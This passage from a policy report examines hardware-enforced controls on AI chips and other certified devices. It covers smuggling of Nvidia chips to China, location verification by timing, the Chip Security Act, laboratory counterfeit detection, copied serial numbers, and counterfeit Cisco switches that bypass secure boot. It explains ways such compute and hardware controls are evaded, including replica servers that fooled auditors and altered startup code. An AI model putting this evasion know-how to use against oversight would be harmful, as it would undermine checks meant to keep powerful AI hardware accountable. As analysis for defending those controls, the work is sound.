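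Brokers do their best business when authorized distributors run out of chips. Early in the pandemic, carmakers canceled chip orders, and when their sales recovered, chip plants were busy making parts for computers and phones. In January 2022 the US Commerce Department reported that buyers' median stock of the hardest-to-get chips had fallen from 40 days' worth in 2019 to less than five in 2021. In April 2022 the head of ASML, the Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines, said an industrial conglomerate was buying washing machines to strip out their chips. The conglomerate knew its chips came from washing machines, but a company buying the same chips from a broker might not.

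During a shortage, many companies order the same part from several sellers and plan to cancel whatever they don't need. When supplies recover, the excess goes to brokers. So a shortage can drive desperate buyers to the gray market and later add surplus stock to it.

Demand for AI has now caused another shortage. Klaudia Cyzio of HTV Alter Technology, a company that tests and stores electronic parts, described it in Evertiq's *HTV Alter Technology's Klaudia Cyzio on component shortages and grey market* (2026). Chipmakers are rationing supplies among their customers, and some manufacturers have turned to brokers. Cyzio said these manufacturers often get parts that are fake or no longer take solder. She advised buying well ahead, including placing a last order before a part goes out of production.

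Cyzio's company would profit if manufacturers took this advice, since it stores parts for decades and restores badly stored ones. Like other test laboratories, it also probably sees more bad parts than a typical buyer. ECIA, whose members gain when buyers avoid brokers, went further in June and said that taking part in the gray market was incompatible with the standards its members had agreed to. Neither Cyzio nor ECIA gave a figure for how many parts sold by brokers are fake.

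A shortage of certified hardware could likewise push laboratories toward brokers, and it would give willing buyers an innocent explanation for dealing with them.

### AI chips diverted to China

AI chips are the hardware most often suggested for a mandate. The United States has restricted their export to China since 2022. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence" of smuggling, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. But on December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

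Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, found that prosecutors described the same three steps in four American cases. A front company buys the chips legally from American suppliers, the paperwork names a customer who never receives them, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends them on to China. Prosecutors have charged eleven people, two of whom have pleaded guilty.

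The table lists the four American cases and an earlier one in Singapore. Apart from the guilty pleas, these are allegations.

| Case | Hardware | What was false, according to prosecutors |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, February 2025 | Servers worth about $390 million | The end users named to the suppliers |
| Florida, November 2025 | 400 A100 chips, plus H100 and H200 chips that officials stopped | The buyer, which posed as a real-estate company, and the destination |
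| Texas, December 2025 | At least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, some of which officials intercepted | The end users and the labels, which carried an invented brand |
| Super Micro, March 2026 | Servers worth about $510 million | The end user and the machines shown to inspectors |
| California, October 2026 | Servers worth more than $300 million | The shipping paperwork |

The California defendant, Greg Lui, sent his servers through third countries, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) lists a fifth U.S. prosecution and describes similar methods, including relabeling goods and using companies that looked legitimate.

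Nearly everything in the last column concerns people and documents. The chips were genuine Nvidia products, so they would have passed any authenticity test, including attestation, which doesn't show who has a chip.

The Super Micro case is a partial exception. Super Micro builds servers around Nvidia's chips, and one of its founders is among the defendants. Prosecutors allege that the group set out thousands of non-working replicas for inspectors to count after the real servers had gone to China, and used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas. The replicas fooled an auditor instead of the usual target, a buyer. Attestation would have exposed them immediately, because a non-working server can't sign a random number.

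Inspections can also fail because a customer doesn't let inspectors look. Huang told the senators that data centers often leave servers in their boxes for weeks or months. When Nvidia checked its shipments to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes," he said (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Nvidia's top lawyer then stopped sales to Megaspeed. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is investigating.

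In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers containing Nvidia's advanced B300 chips. The defendants included Super Micro employees and a senior Nvidia manager, whom prosecutors called the central figure, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

### How much diversion matters to a mandate

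Aarne and Petrie were willing to tolerate small leaks because dangerous AI projects need many chips, but these leaks were large. If a server with eight AI chips costs around $350,000, then $974 million would buy about 2,800 servers, or 22,000 chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 less capable chips. FDD Action (2026), which lobbies for tighter controls, cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek trained a later model on smuggled chips from Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200 and B300.

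Still, diversion does less damage to a mandate than to an export ban, because a diverted chip with a working proof check would still block forbidden jobs in Shenzhen. Its new owner would have to defeat the check, but could work on it in a private laboratory for as long as necessary, without inspections. The chips in these prosecutions have no proof check. If a mandate began tomorrow, they would already be look-alike devices, and their owners would be unlikely to register them.

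Some buyers can rent chips in a data center outside China instead of smuggling them in. A mandate would handle this better than an export ban does, because the check would run regardless of the customer's location.

### Repaired and modified GPUs

A smuggled chip is worth more if someone can repair it. Nvidia doesn't service restricted chips in China, but Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies there did. One said it was repairing up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month and had built a room of servers to test them under data-center conditions. So a manufacturer can't count on withholding repairs to take diverted chips out of use.

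Other workshops rebuild consumer graphics cards for AI. They usually start with Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. A technician removes the GPU from its circuit board, solders it to a new board with room for more memory chips, and fits a flatter cooler so that several cards can sit side by side in a server. The rebuilt card has 48 gigabytes, enough to run considerably larger models.

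If the part of certified hardware that does the checking sits on the circuit board, a workshop can evade the check by moving the GPU to another board. The rebuilt cards show that this move is already routine for a skilled technician with the right equipment. Petrie and Aarne's secure enclosure, or a guarantee processor on the same silicon as the GPU, should prevent this evasion. The rebuilt cards also show that exempting consumer cards, as Aarne and Petrie probably would, leaves a supply of chips that people can upgrade.

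### Forged orders for military-grade chips

Sellers of restricted chips often ask buyers for an end-user statement that says who will use the chips and for what. In October 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors indicted ten company leaders who had allegedly gotten around this check by ordering in the name of Taiwan's defense research institute. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan indicts 10 for smuggling US military-grade chips to China* relays the allegations from the United Daily News. The chips came from the American companies Texas Instruments and Analog Devices and left Taiwan marked as made there. Investigators believe they went to Chinese research units that build missiles and military radar.

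Few customers are more convincing to a chipmaker than a defense institute, so its name is useful to a forger. The makers could have protected themselves by calling the institute at a number they already had, or by requiring it to sign its orders cryptographically. The authority enforcing a mandate would need similar checks on buyers of certified machines, because a machine's security features don't verify who is buying it.

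For ordinary parts, nobody asks for a statement. *Officials warn of transshipment risks as strategic tech reaches Russia* (Chuang, 2026) reports that Ukraine found Japanese-made components in about 90 percent of the cruise missiles and drones that Russia used in attacks. Most were civilian parts that had come through third countries. The figure is the share of weapons with at least one such part, so it doesn't show how many parts got through. It does suggest that sanctions have not kept common components away from a determined buyer. A drone maker that wanted to avoid a certified flight controller could probably build its own from parts like these.

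### Location verification

If authentication can't show where a chip is, timing can help. A server at a known place challenges the chip, as in attestation, and measures how long the signed answer takes. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways. If the answer takes *t* milliseconds, then

distance ≤ 100 × *t* kilometers

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds is at most about 400 kilometers away by fiber. It can't be in Shanghai, roughly 3,800 kilometers away, because the round trip would take at least 38 milliseconds by fiber, or about 25 by a perfectly direct radio link. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but can't make it seem closer. Measurements from several servers can narrow down the chip's position.

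Real networks add delays, so the method is imprecise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that it can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not one warehouse from another. The method also works only if the private key has stayed in the chip, because a computer in Singapore with a copy of the key could answer for a chip elsewhere.

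Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence. It combines signal delays with server data and covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free. On November 30, 2026, three days before Huang's testimony, Nvidia said it would require non-American "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips, to use it. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start.

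A chip can't respond to a remote check while it is boxed or disconnected from the internet. Since data centers may leave servers boxed for months, a missing response is at first only weak evidence of smuggling, and a smuggler could use those months to get the chips to China. The scheme would need rules for how long a chip may go without responding before an inspector visits, and for what happens to the customer if the chip is missing.

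### The Chip Security Act and the objections to it

In 2025, Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who once designed chips for physics experiments, planned a stronger measure. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, his bill would direct regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for stopping unlicensed ones from starting up, which would effectively be a proof check.

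The Chip Security Act, which Foster later cosponsored, is mainly about tracking. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) listed several acceptable methods, including regular audits at the approved site, certifications by American companies that kept control of their chips, and timed signals to a trusted server. An exporter who chose audits would not need to change the chip, but would rely on the kind of inspection that the Super Micro defendants allegedly fooled with replicas.

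The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by voice vote on March 26, 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the bill would cost the government $12 million through 2031, if Congress provided the money. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to add it to the annual defense bill. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on December 3, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The defense bill had not yet passed on December 4, but Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. If the act became law, the Commerce Department would have to require location tracking or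 inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

Tom's Hardware's *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China* notes that Nvidia opposed mandatory tracking even while building its own tool. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, made the company's most detailed public argument in August 2025, against hidden back doors and remote kill switches. He said these would give hackers a permanent weakness to exploit and would damage trust in American technology. He accepted monitoring software that customers choose to run. His argument is a serious objection to Foster's idea of chips that refuse to start and to any certified-hardware mandate that lets an authority shut machines down. It applies much less to a timed signal, which reveals a chip's rough location but can't turn it off.

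The worry about trust has some basis, since Chinese officials summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected tracking and back doors in its H20 chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association makes a similar point about foreign customers, and calls the required features "complex, costly, and unproven" in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Both the association and GeoComply, which sells location checks and supports the bill, have money at stake.

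Trade associations also wanted proof that the technology works "at a global deployment scale" before any law required it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replied that nobody can prove this without deploying it, and pointed to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia's 100,000 monitored GPUs have since weakened the claim that tracking is untested, but a test on willing customers doesn't show how well the software works on one trying to hide a few thousand chips.

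## Inspection, serial numbers and traceability records

Laboratory tests can't identify a genuine chip as smuggled, but they help detect fakes, because disguising an old chip as new usually leaves traces. Buyers can also look for an identifying mark or check a record of where a part has been. Engineers developed these methods for ordinary counterfeits, but under a mandate the methods would have to work on a device that may be new, well made and missing only its proof check.

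### What laboratory tests detect

A typical chip has a die, the small piece of silicon that carries the circuit, inside a sealed package with metal legs. Counterfeiters mostly work on the outside, so laboratories start there. SMT, the laboratory that examined GAO's undercover purchases, ran up to nine tests on each of the 12 orders with real part numbers. It skipped some solvent tests on parts that were unsuitable for them. The failures in this table come from GAO's results:

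| Test | What it can reveal | Orders that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | Scratches, mismatched surfaces, poor printing, repaired legs | 12 of 12 |
| Measuring the package | Wrong dimensions | 1 of 12 |
| Ordinary solvents, including acetone | False printing and coatings that dissolve | 4 of 6 |
| Dynasolve, a solvent that breaks down epoxy | Coatings that resist acetone | 3 of 4 |
| X-ray fluorescence | Wrong metals in the legs | 6 of 12 |
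| X-ray imaging | Different dies or wiring in supposedly identical chips | 3 of 12 |
| Scanning electron microscopy | Fine marks from sanding or grinding | 10 of 12 |
| Soldering | Legs that no longer take solder properly | 1 of 12 |
| Opening the package | A die with the wrong maker, part number or date | 9 of 12 |

A test that exposes one counterfeit part can miss another. Two orders of voltage regulators passed electron microscopy and X-ray imaging, but X-ray fluorescence found none of the lead that military specifications require in the legs, and the opened packages contained different versions of the die. One order of memory chips had the right metals, an acceptable die and printing that survived ordinary solvents, but was exposed as counterfeit by electron microscopy and the solvent Dynasolve.

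Every order failed visual inspection, but this does not show that the expensive equipment is unnecessary. GAO bought scarce parts from the cheapest vendors, and more careful counterfeiters leave fewer scratches. The results also do not show how often SMT would have rejected a genuine part, since GAO sent it no parts known to be genuine.

### Electrical tests and signs of age

None of SMT's nine tests checked whether a chip worked. Electrical tests do this by measuring currents and voltages and running the chip's functions, but they can also miss fakes. *Counterfeit Electronic Components Identification* (Goetz and Varma, 2017) describes a case at the defense contractor Northrop Grumman in which two control boards for an antenna failed because a memory chip from a broker could not write to certain addresses at full speed. According to the account in SMT007 Magazine, an outside laboratory's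 electrical tests pointed to several kinds of die among the chips, but few failed a retest. The chips had come with a certificate of compliance with military specifications.

Recycled chips are especially hard to detect because they are genuine and often still work. *Silicon Dating* (Williams, Lind and colleagues, 2020) looks for wear in SRAM, a common type of memory. Each SRAM cell has two opposing halves, and whichever switches on first at power-up determines whether the cell starts as a 0 or a 1. In a new chip, roughly half the cells start as 1s. When a cell holds a 0 for a long time, the wear makes it more likely to start as a 1. Most software stores more 0s than 1s, so a used chip tends to start with too many 1s.

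When the used chips had the equivalent of five years' use, this method correctly classified 84.1 percent of chips as new or used, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy rose to 92.0 percent if the tester knew what software the chip had been running. With about five months' use, the figures were 72.9 and 82.8 percent.

These results come from 2,000 simulated chips, half new and half used. Williams and colleagues modeled them on 18 real new chips and five they had aged for 156 hours at high voltage and temperature. All were the same model of microcontroller, a small computer on one chip. The method did much worse, with a best accuracy of about 70 percent, on a chip whose memory had held English text, which has a more even mix of 0s and 1s.

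Safa, Mosavirik and Tajik (2023), in *Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis*, tested a method that works on a chip already soldered to a board. They sent signals into the board's power wiring and measured the reflections, which change as transistors wear. They measured 12 genuine boards of one type and 10 of another, then aged one chip of each type for 216 hours at high voltage. Both aged chips stood out clearly from the genuine ones, but two chips are too few to estimate how often the method would miss a used chip. The same genuine boards also set the baseline, so the test could not fairly measure false alarms.

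Better tests for wear would help buyers avoid chips that are about to fail, but they would do little to enforce a mandate, because a new look-alike would show no wear.

### The AS6171 standard

The main standard for detecting counterfeit parts is AS6171, which SAE International, an engineering standards body, issued in 2016. It covers parts from brokers and parts without a record leading back to the original maker (SAE International, *AS6171 Test Methods Standard*, 2016). Azarian, the committee's chairman, writes in *SAE AS6171* (2022) that the standard lists 69 possible signs of counterfeiting, such as broken internal wires and traces of old printing. The laboratory chooses its tests according to the risk, which depends on the part, the supplier and the harm a failure could do.

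For complex chips at the middle of five risk levels, the standard calls for ten tests. They include visual inspection, X-rays, opening the package and a basic electrical test. The target at this level is 65 percent confidence of detecting a defect. That sounds low, but a fake often has several defects. If the laboratory has an independent 65 percent chance of finding each of three defects, the chance that it finds at least one is

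1 − 0.35³ ≈ 0.96

or about 96 percent. A better fake with only one defect would escape 35 percent of the time.

For many tests, laboratories examine only a sample of the chips, partly because opening a package usually ruins the chip. *AS6171 Working Document*, a checklist from the accreditation body PJLA (2023), says a laboratory must stop testing a lot as soon as it finds one suspect part. The customer then decides whether to continue. This rule helps only if the sample includes a fake. Electron microscopy usually covers two chips from a lot, according to GAO. If 5 percent of the lot is fake, two randomly chosen chips will include a fake about 10 percent of the time. The laboratory would have to examine 45 chips to have a 90 percent chance of including one.

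When a lot passes, the laboratory certifies only that its tests found no evidence of counterfeiting, not that the parts are authentic. The version Azarian described did not cover tampered parts, which matters a great deal for a mandate because a certified chip with its proof check removed is a tampered part.

Das (2026), in *CALCE/SMTA Counterfeit Symposium in its Twentieth Year*, reported in April that the committee was working on a full revision. It would cover tampering and methods for testing whole assemblies, such as a synthesizer's controller board. One new method, netlist assurance, recovers a map of the circuit from the physical chip and examines it for behavior the designer did not intend. In principle, this could reveal that a signature check was missing from the silicon. It would be slow and expensive, though, and a laboratory that had to take the chip apart could not certify that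 same chip for use.

### How accurate laboratories are

Richman, Azarian and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Standards-Based Counterfeit Microelectronics Detection Methods*, published what they call the first quantitative data on how individual tests perform. A laboratory following AS6171 was effective at detecting remarked and cloned chips. But two of the cloned models had few defects, all of which a counterfeiter could have corrected. Azarian chaired the committee responsible for the standard, so he has an interest in its success. Vakil, Niknia and colleagues (2020) say in *Learning Assisted Side Channel Delay Test for Detection of Recycled ICs* that such tests are expensive, slow and bad at detecting recycled chips, but they were proposing a replacement.

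Laboratories that follow the same standard can also report different findings. Richman (2022) described a blind study at a counterfeit-parts symposium in which laboratories received five models of chip, including remarked parts and clones. The laboratories reported substantially different defects, though visual inspection worked particularly well on every model.

At the same symposium, Foster (2022), of the US military's Defense Logistics Agency, summarized exercises in which several laboratories tested the same parts. Error rates, counting both missed fakes and false alarms, were typically above 10 percent and reached 64 percent. Laboratories with higher staff turnover were less accurate. Results improved from year to year, apparently because the organizers told the laboratories about their errors.

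Software might make inspections more consistent. In *FedEDAuth*, Lodge, Aklekar and colleagues (2026) trained an AI model to recognize counterfeits from photographs, and it classified 94.17 percent correctly. They used 6,387 images but made the 3,000 counterfeit ones by adding digital overlays. A model trained on artificial defects such as scratches may miss a new coating on a real counterfeit from Shantou.

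Their system lets companies train a shared model without showing each other their photographs. A dishonest participant could therefore train the model to accept fakes, and the team's earlier work had found a way to do this that the usual defenses did not detect. In experiments with 50 participants, the new system identified every malicious one by comparing participants' data with a trusted set of images. Someone would have to assemble that set and keep it from counterfeiters.

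### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good test can produce more false alarms than real ones when fakes are rare. Suppose that a company buys 10,000 lots of chips and 2 percent of them are bad. Its laboratory catches 90 percent of the bad lots and wrongly flags 5 percent of the good ones:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad lots | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Good lots | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
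| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flagged lots, or about 27 percent, are bad. The laboratory wrongly flags only a small share of good lots, but there are 49 times as many good lots as bad ones. If it wrongly flagged 10 percent of good lots, only about 16 percent of the flagged lots would be bad.

The test is still worth doing, because it cuts the share of bad lots among those the company uses from 2 percent to about 0.2 percent. However, the company may throw away 490 good lots. This can be serious for obsolete parts. Foster says a false alarm can delay the search for a replacement by months or years.

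A second test can help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, about 87 percent of the lots that failed both tests would be bad, but it would also clear 18 of the bad lots the first test had caught. In practice the mistakes would often coincide, since a scratch from careless handling could mislead both inspectors.

Buyers can get more reliable results by testing parts they already have reason to doubt. If 30 percent of a broker's lots were bad, about 89 percent of the lots flagged by the same test would be bad. By contrast, an authority enforcing a mandate would flag mostly certified machines if it inspected every synthesizer in a country where look-alikes were rare. It would need a quick way to recheck flagged machines to avoid shutting down honest laboratories.

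### Copied serial numbers

A manufacturer can make inspection easier by giving each device a serial number and letting buyers look it up. Suppose it has sold a million boards, each with a random 12-digit number. A number a counterfeiter invents has a one-in-a-million chance of matching a real board, so a single lookup will almost certainly expose the counterfeit.

Copying a real number is much easier. A counterfeiter can read one off a genuine board or find it in a photograph from an online listing. The defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly moved the real stickers onto their replicas. A lookup then confirms that the number is genuine, even though the buyer has a fake. The manufacturer can discover the copy only when two holders report the same number.

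Suppose 100 devices share one number, and each owner independently has a probability *p* of checking it. The copy goes unnoticed if nobody checks or only one person does, so the chance of exposing it is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ − 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)⁹⁹

If a counterfeiter prints the same serial number on 100 devices, inspectors can detect the duplication once they have checked and recorded two of them. If each device independently has a 1 percent chance of being checked, the chance that at least two are checked is about 26 percent. If each has a 10 percent chance, it is about 99.97 percent, so modest levels of checking are enough to catch a counterfeiter who prints the same number on everything.

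A more careful counterfeiter would copy the serial numbers from 100 genuine boards and use each once. A fake would then be exposed only if both its owner and the genuine board's owner checked the number. If each owner has a 10 percent chance of checking, each fake has a 1 percent chance of being exposed, so the manufacturer would find one of the 100 on average. Even if 90 percent of owners checked, about a fifth of the fakes would escape.

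Serial numbers from scrapped boards would be even safer for the counterfeiter, because no other owner is left to report them. To retire those numbers, the manufacturer would need recyclers to tell it which boards they had destroyed, and workshops like the ones in Shantou would have no reason to do so.

When two reports conflict, the manufacturer still has to work out which board is genuine. Sales records can help. If the manufacturer sold the board to a university in Ohio and the university still has it, a board with the same number offered by a dealer in Florida is suspect.

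### The comparison with medicines

Medicine regulators have dealt with low checking rates by making the checks compulsory. Since 2019, the European Union has required a unique code on most packs of prescription medicine. The manufacturer enters the code in a database, and the pharmacist scans the pack and retires the code before handing over the medicine. Scanning a second pack with the same code raises an alarm. The United States has also phased in unique codes and electronic records under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013.

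If a counterfeiter copies the code from a European medicine pack onto one fake, the copy will probably cause an alarm, provided both packs go through pharmacies. If the fake arrives first, the genuine pack may trigger the alarm instead. The system can't protect someone who buys pills from an illegal website.

Medicines are easier to track than electronics because a pharmacy usually dispenses each pack once. A synthesizer board may work for ten years and pass through three laboratories and a repair shop. An authority could adapt the pharmacy system by requiring dealers to register every sale and owners to confirm every year that they still have the board. It would investigate whenever two people registered the same serial number. This would cost more per board than scanning a pack once, but there would be far fewer synthesizers than packs of pills.

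### DNA ink, SHIELD and package fingerprints

Another approach is a mark that is harder to copy. In 2012 the Defense Logistics Agency began requiring suppliers of certain microchips to mark them with ink containing plant DNA. The ink came from one company, Applied DNA Sciences, which prepared a different DNA sequence for each supplier. An inspector could swab the mark and send the sample to a laboratory to identify the supplier.

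The DNA ink was hard to imitate, but it identified whoever had applied it, and that might be a broker rather than the chipmaker. A broker who had unknowingly bought remarked chips would have put authentic DNA on counterfeit parts. Chipmakers objected to the requirement, and the agency later took over the marking itself. Its mark could show that the agency had handled a chip, but not who had made it.

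DARPA's SHIELD program, announced in 2014, aimed to authenticate chips by building a tiny chiplet into each package. The chiplet would measure a tenth of a millimeter on each side, cost less than a cent, and contain a secret key and sensors to detect tampering. An inspector would hold a probe to the package to power the chiplet and read its response. Trying to move the chiplet to another package would probably break it. These were design goals, and there is little sign that chipmakers adopted the technology widely.

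Package fingerprinting identifies a chip by the fine texture of its package, which varies even between chips from the same mold, so it needs no added part. A camera at the factory records the texture, and a buyer later photographs the chip and compares the two images. In the study that Richman described, machine-vision systems correctly identified previously registered parts, though the technology needed further development.

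A chip's fingerprint has to be registered while someone still knows that the chip is genuine, so fingerprints can't authenticate old chips that nobody photographed. They also identify only the outside of the chip's package. If an owner changed a synthesizer's software to disable its signature check, every fingerprint would still match.

### Shared ledgers

Even a reliable mark has to lead to a reliable record. Balla, Zhao and Koushanfar (2024), in *ICtoken*, propose keeping these records on a blockchain, a ledger that many organizations hold copies of and that nobody can easily alter afterward. Each chip would have a digital token showing its owner and whether it was new from the factory, on a circuit board or in a finished product. The system would handle a chip like this:

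1. After manufacture, a registered owner enters the chip's identifier. The ledger rejects an identifier that already has a token.
2. To sell the chip, the owner signs a transfer with a private key, and the token passes to the buyer.
3. When a manufacturer puts the chip on a circuit board, it links the tokens of all the chips on that board. It can later link several boards into one product.
4. Anyone checking the chip can follow its token back through each earlier owner to the first entry.

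A ledger like this would have made the Navy helicopter's transistors much easier to trace, if all seven companies had used it. It would also have shown that one owner had sent the parts away as scrap, if that owner had recorded the disposal.

But a ledger can only be as accurate as its entries. A factory making unauthorized chips could register them before anyone else claimed their identifiers. A dishonest dealer could transfer a genuine token along with a fake chip, then sell the real chip to someone who doesn't ask for a token. Rejecting duplicate entries would not prevent the dealer's swap, because only one token would exist.

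The buyer could catch the dealer if the chip itself held an identifier that the buyer could read and the dealer couldn't copy. Balla and colleagues point to physically unclonable functions, which Petrie and Aarne considered for locking firmware, as an established way to provide one. If the chip had only a printed number, the ledger would be a more elaborate version of the manufacturer's serial-number list.

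### Why willing buyers escape the records

Records are most useful to a laboratory that wants a certified synthesizer and has time to check before paying. The laboratory can look up the serial number, ask the manufacturer who bought the board, and refuse the sale if the answer doesn't match the dealer's account. If the manufacturer later finds a duplicate, it can warn both owners. These checks don't require an electron microscope, and they would make it much harder to sell fakes to careful buyers.

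Someone who wants an unchecked synthesizer will not look up its serial number. If 99 people knowingly buy boards with the same copied number and never report it, the genuine owner could look up the number every day without discovering the copies. An authority could require owners to register, but a terrorist group would presumably ignore the rule or give the number of someone else's certified board. A buyer could also give someone else's number to a reagent supplier that asked for one before shipping, because a printed number is easy to copy.

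An owner who removes the check from a certified synthesizer doesn't need a false serial number, because the machine keeps its real one, with an accurate history going back to the factory. Inspectors might catch that owner with a test job, since they could use the register to find the machine. If someone builds a controller from ordinary parts and never registers it, inspectors will have no record of it.

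## Whether a device's cryptographic identity can be faked

A chip that never reveals its private key should be much harder to copy than a printed serial number. Cisco puts such chips in its 6000 Series network switches and says they make it impossible to clone or spoof a switch's identity. But counterfeiters have sold working copies of an older Cisco switch without needing to clone an identity, even though the switch's software was supposed to detect copies.

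### The counterfeit Cisco switches

In fall 2019 an IT company updated the software on some Catalyst 2960-X switches, which connect the computers in an office network, and the switches stopped working. At startup they displayed a warning that Cisco might not have made them. Going back to the old software didn't help. While negotiating replacements with the vendor, the company learned that the switches were counterfeit and gave two of them to the security firm F-Secure. *The Fake Cisco* (Janushkevich, 2020) compares those two with a genuine switch from an authorized distributor.

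A genuine Cisco 2960-X checks both its software and its hardware as it starts. A small security processor inside the main chip runs first, and each piece of software then checks Cisco's signature on the next one before starting it, which keeps altered software from running on Cisco's hardware. Once the main software is running, it checks that the hardware came from Cisco, which keeps the software from being used on hardware made by anyone else.

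The counterfeits got past both checks. On the first, which Janushkevich calls Counterfeit A, someone had wired a small extra circuit board to a memory chip that the security processor relies on. On Counterfeit B, the counterfeiters had replaced that chip with an unmarked component and redesigned the main board to fit it. Altered startup code could then pass the signature check and switch off the hardware check. The weakness is a well-known type called time-of-check to time-of-use, in which data can change after a device checks it but before the device uses it. F-Secure demonstrated it on Counterfeit A but could not confirm how Counterfeit B worked, because the data in the unmarked component appeared to be encrypted.

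The main software stored on A was identical to Cisco's, so an inspector could not have detected the counterfeit by comparing the stored file with Cisco's original. The counterfeit altered the software only in working memory, each time the switch started.

The update exposed the fakes by accident when it overwrote the altered startup code, so the hardware check ran as Cisco had intended. If the company using the switches had never updated them, they might have worked for years.

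F-Secure was mainly looking for a back door, and was reasonably confident that there wasn't one. The changes it found served only to defeat authenticity and licensing checks, so the counterfeiters probably just wanted to sell switches. That conclusion is weaker for B, because of the data nobody could read.

The counterfeiters had exploited a flaw in Cisco's design. SecurityWeek's *Cisco Investigating Report of Vulnerability Found in Counterfeit Switches* first reported that F-Secure did not know whether genuine switches also had the flaw, then added an update saying they did. Janushkevich traced the flaw to code built permanently into the chip, which a software update normally can't change.

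The makers of these two switches defeated a security check because it would otherwise have blocked their sales. This weakens the hope that ordinary counterfeiters would have no interest in defeating the checks a mandate relies on. Counterfeit B also took serious investment. Its makers either had Cisco's design files or reconstructed the board from genuine boards. Two switches from one buyer aren't enough to show how common such fakes are.

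The counterfeit switch's makers could turn off the check because it ran on the switch itself. Someone faking a certified synthesizer might not be able to do that, because a company selling reagents would run its half of an attestation on its own computers.

### Checking the switch from outside

In April 2022, Cisco urged owners of the same switches, which it said were widespread on the gray market, to install software that supports attestation (Cisco, 2022). The owner types in a random number, and the switch returns a signature and three certificates. Two of the certificates should match those on Cisco's website. The third gives a model and serial number, which should match the ones the switch reports. A counterfeit without a genuine security chip should not be able to produce the signature.

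However, Cisco's instructions never have the owner verify the signature. They tell owners to choose a new random number each time (the example uses 123), but the notice's three steps cover only the certificates and the serial number. Certificates aren't secret, so an owner who followed the steps exactly could accept a fake that had copied a real switch's certificates. An authority enforcing a mandate would do better to distribute a program that runs the whole check, since few laboratories would notice a missing step.

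### Flaws in the checking code

In May 2025 Cisco (2025) disclosed another weakness in the same family of switches. The switches did not verify the signatures on certain files they might load at startup, so someone with physical access could run their own code every time the switch started. Cisco's testers found the flaw, the company knew of no malicious use, and a free update fixed it.

Such mistakes recur. AUSCERT (2019), an Australian computer emergency team, relayed Cisco's warning about an improper check in the code that updates its secure boot hardware, which verifies software at startup. In March 2026, Cisco disclosed a way to bypass secure boot in its newer Catalyst 9200 switches (Cisco, 2026). All these flaws were in the code around the cryptography, which was itself sound.

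The software that checks a device can also be flawed. Tangem sells cards that store cryptocurrency keys, and its Android app checks that a card is genuine. In May 2025, the blog of Ledger Donjon, a competitor's security laboratory, reported a way to bypass this check.

Updates protect honest owners from flaws like these. A buyer who wants to evade the mandate would keep the flawed version, so a reagent supplier would have to refuse to supply any synthesizer whose attestation showed that version. But this check would fail if the flaw let altered software pass as the approved version.

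### The leaked HDCP master key

Some identity schemes have depended on a single secret. HDCP encrypts high-definition video as it passes between devices, such as from a disc player to a television, and lets each device confirm that the other is licensed. In September 2010 someone posted its master key online. Intel, whose subsidiary licensed the system, confirmed that the key could authenticate a device, according to Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*.

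CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*, by the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, explains why this was fatal. Every HDCP device has a public key and a private key, and the licensing authority calculates the private key from the public one using the master key. The principle is easier to see with small numbers. Suppose the master key is 7 and each private key is the public key multiplied by 7:

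| | Public key | Private key | Private key × other device's public key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc player | 3 | 21 | 21 × 5 = 105 |
| Television | 5 | 35 | 35 × 3 = 105 |

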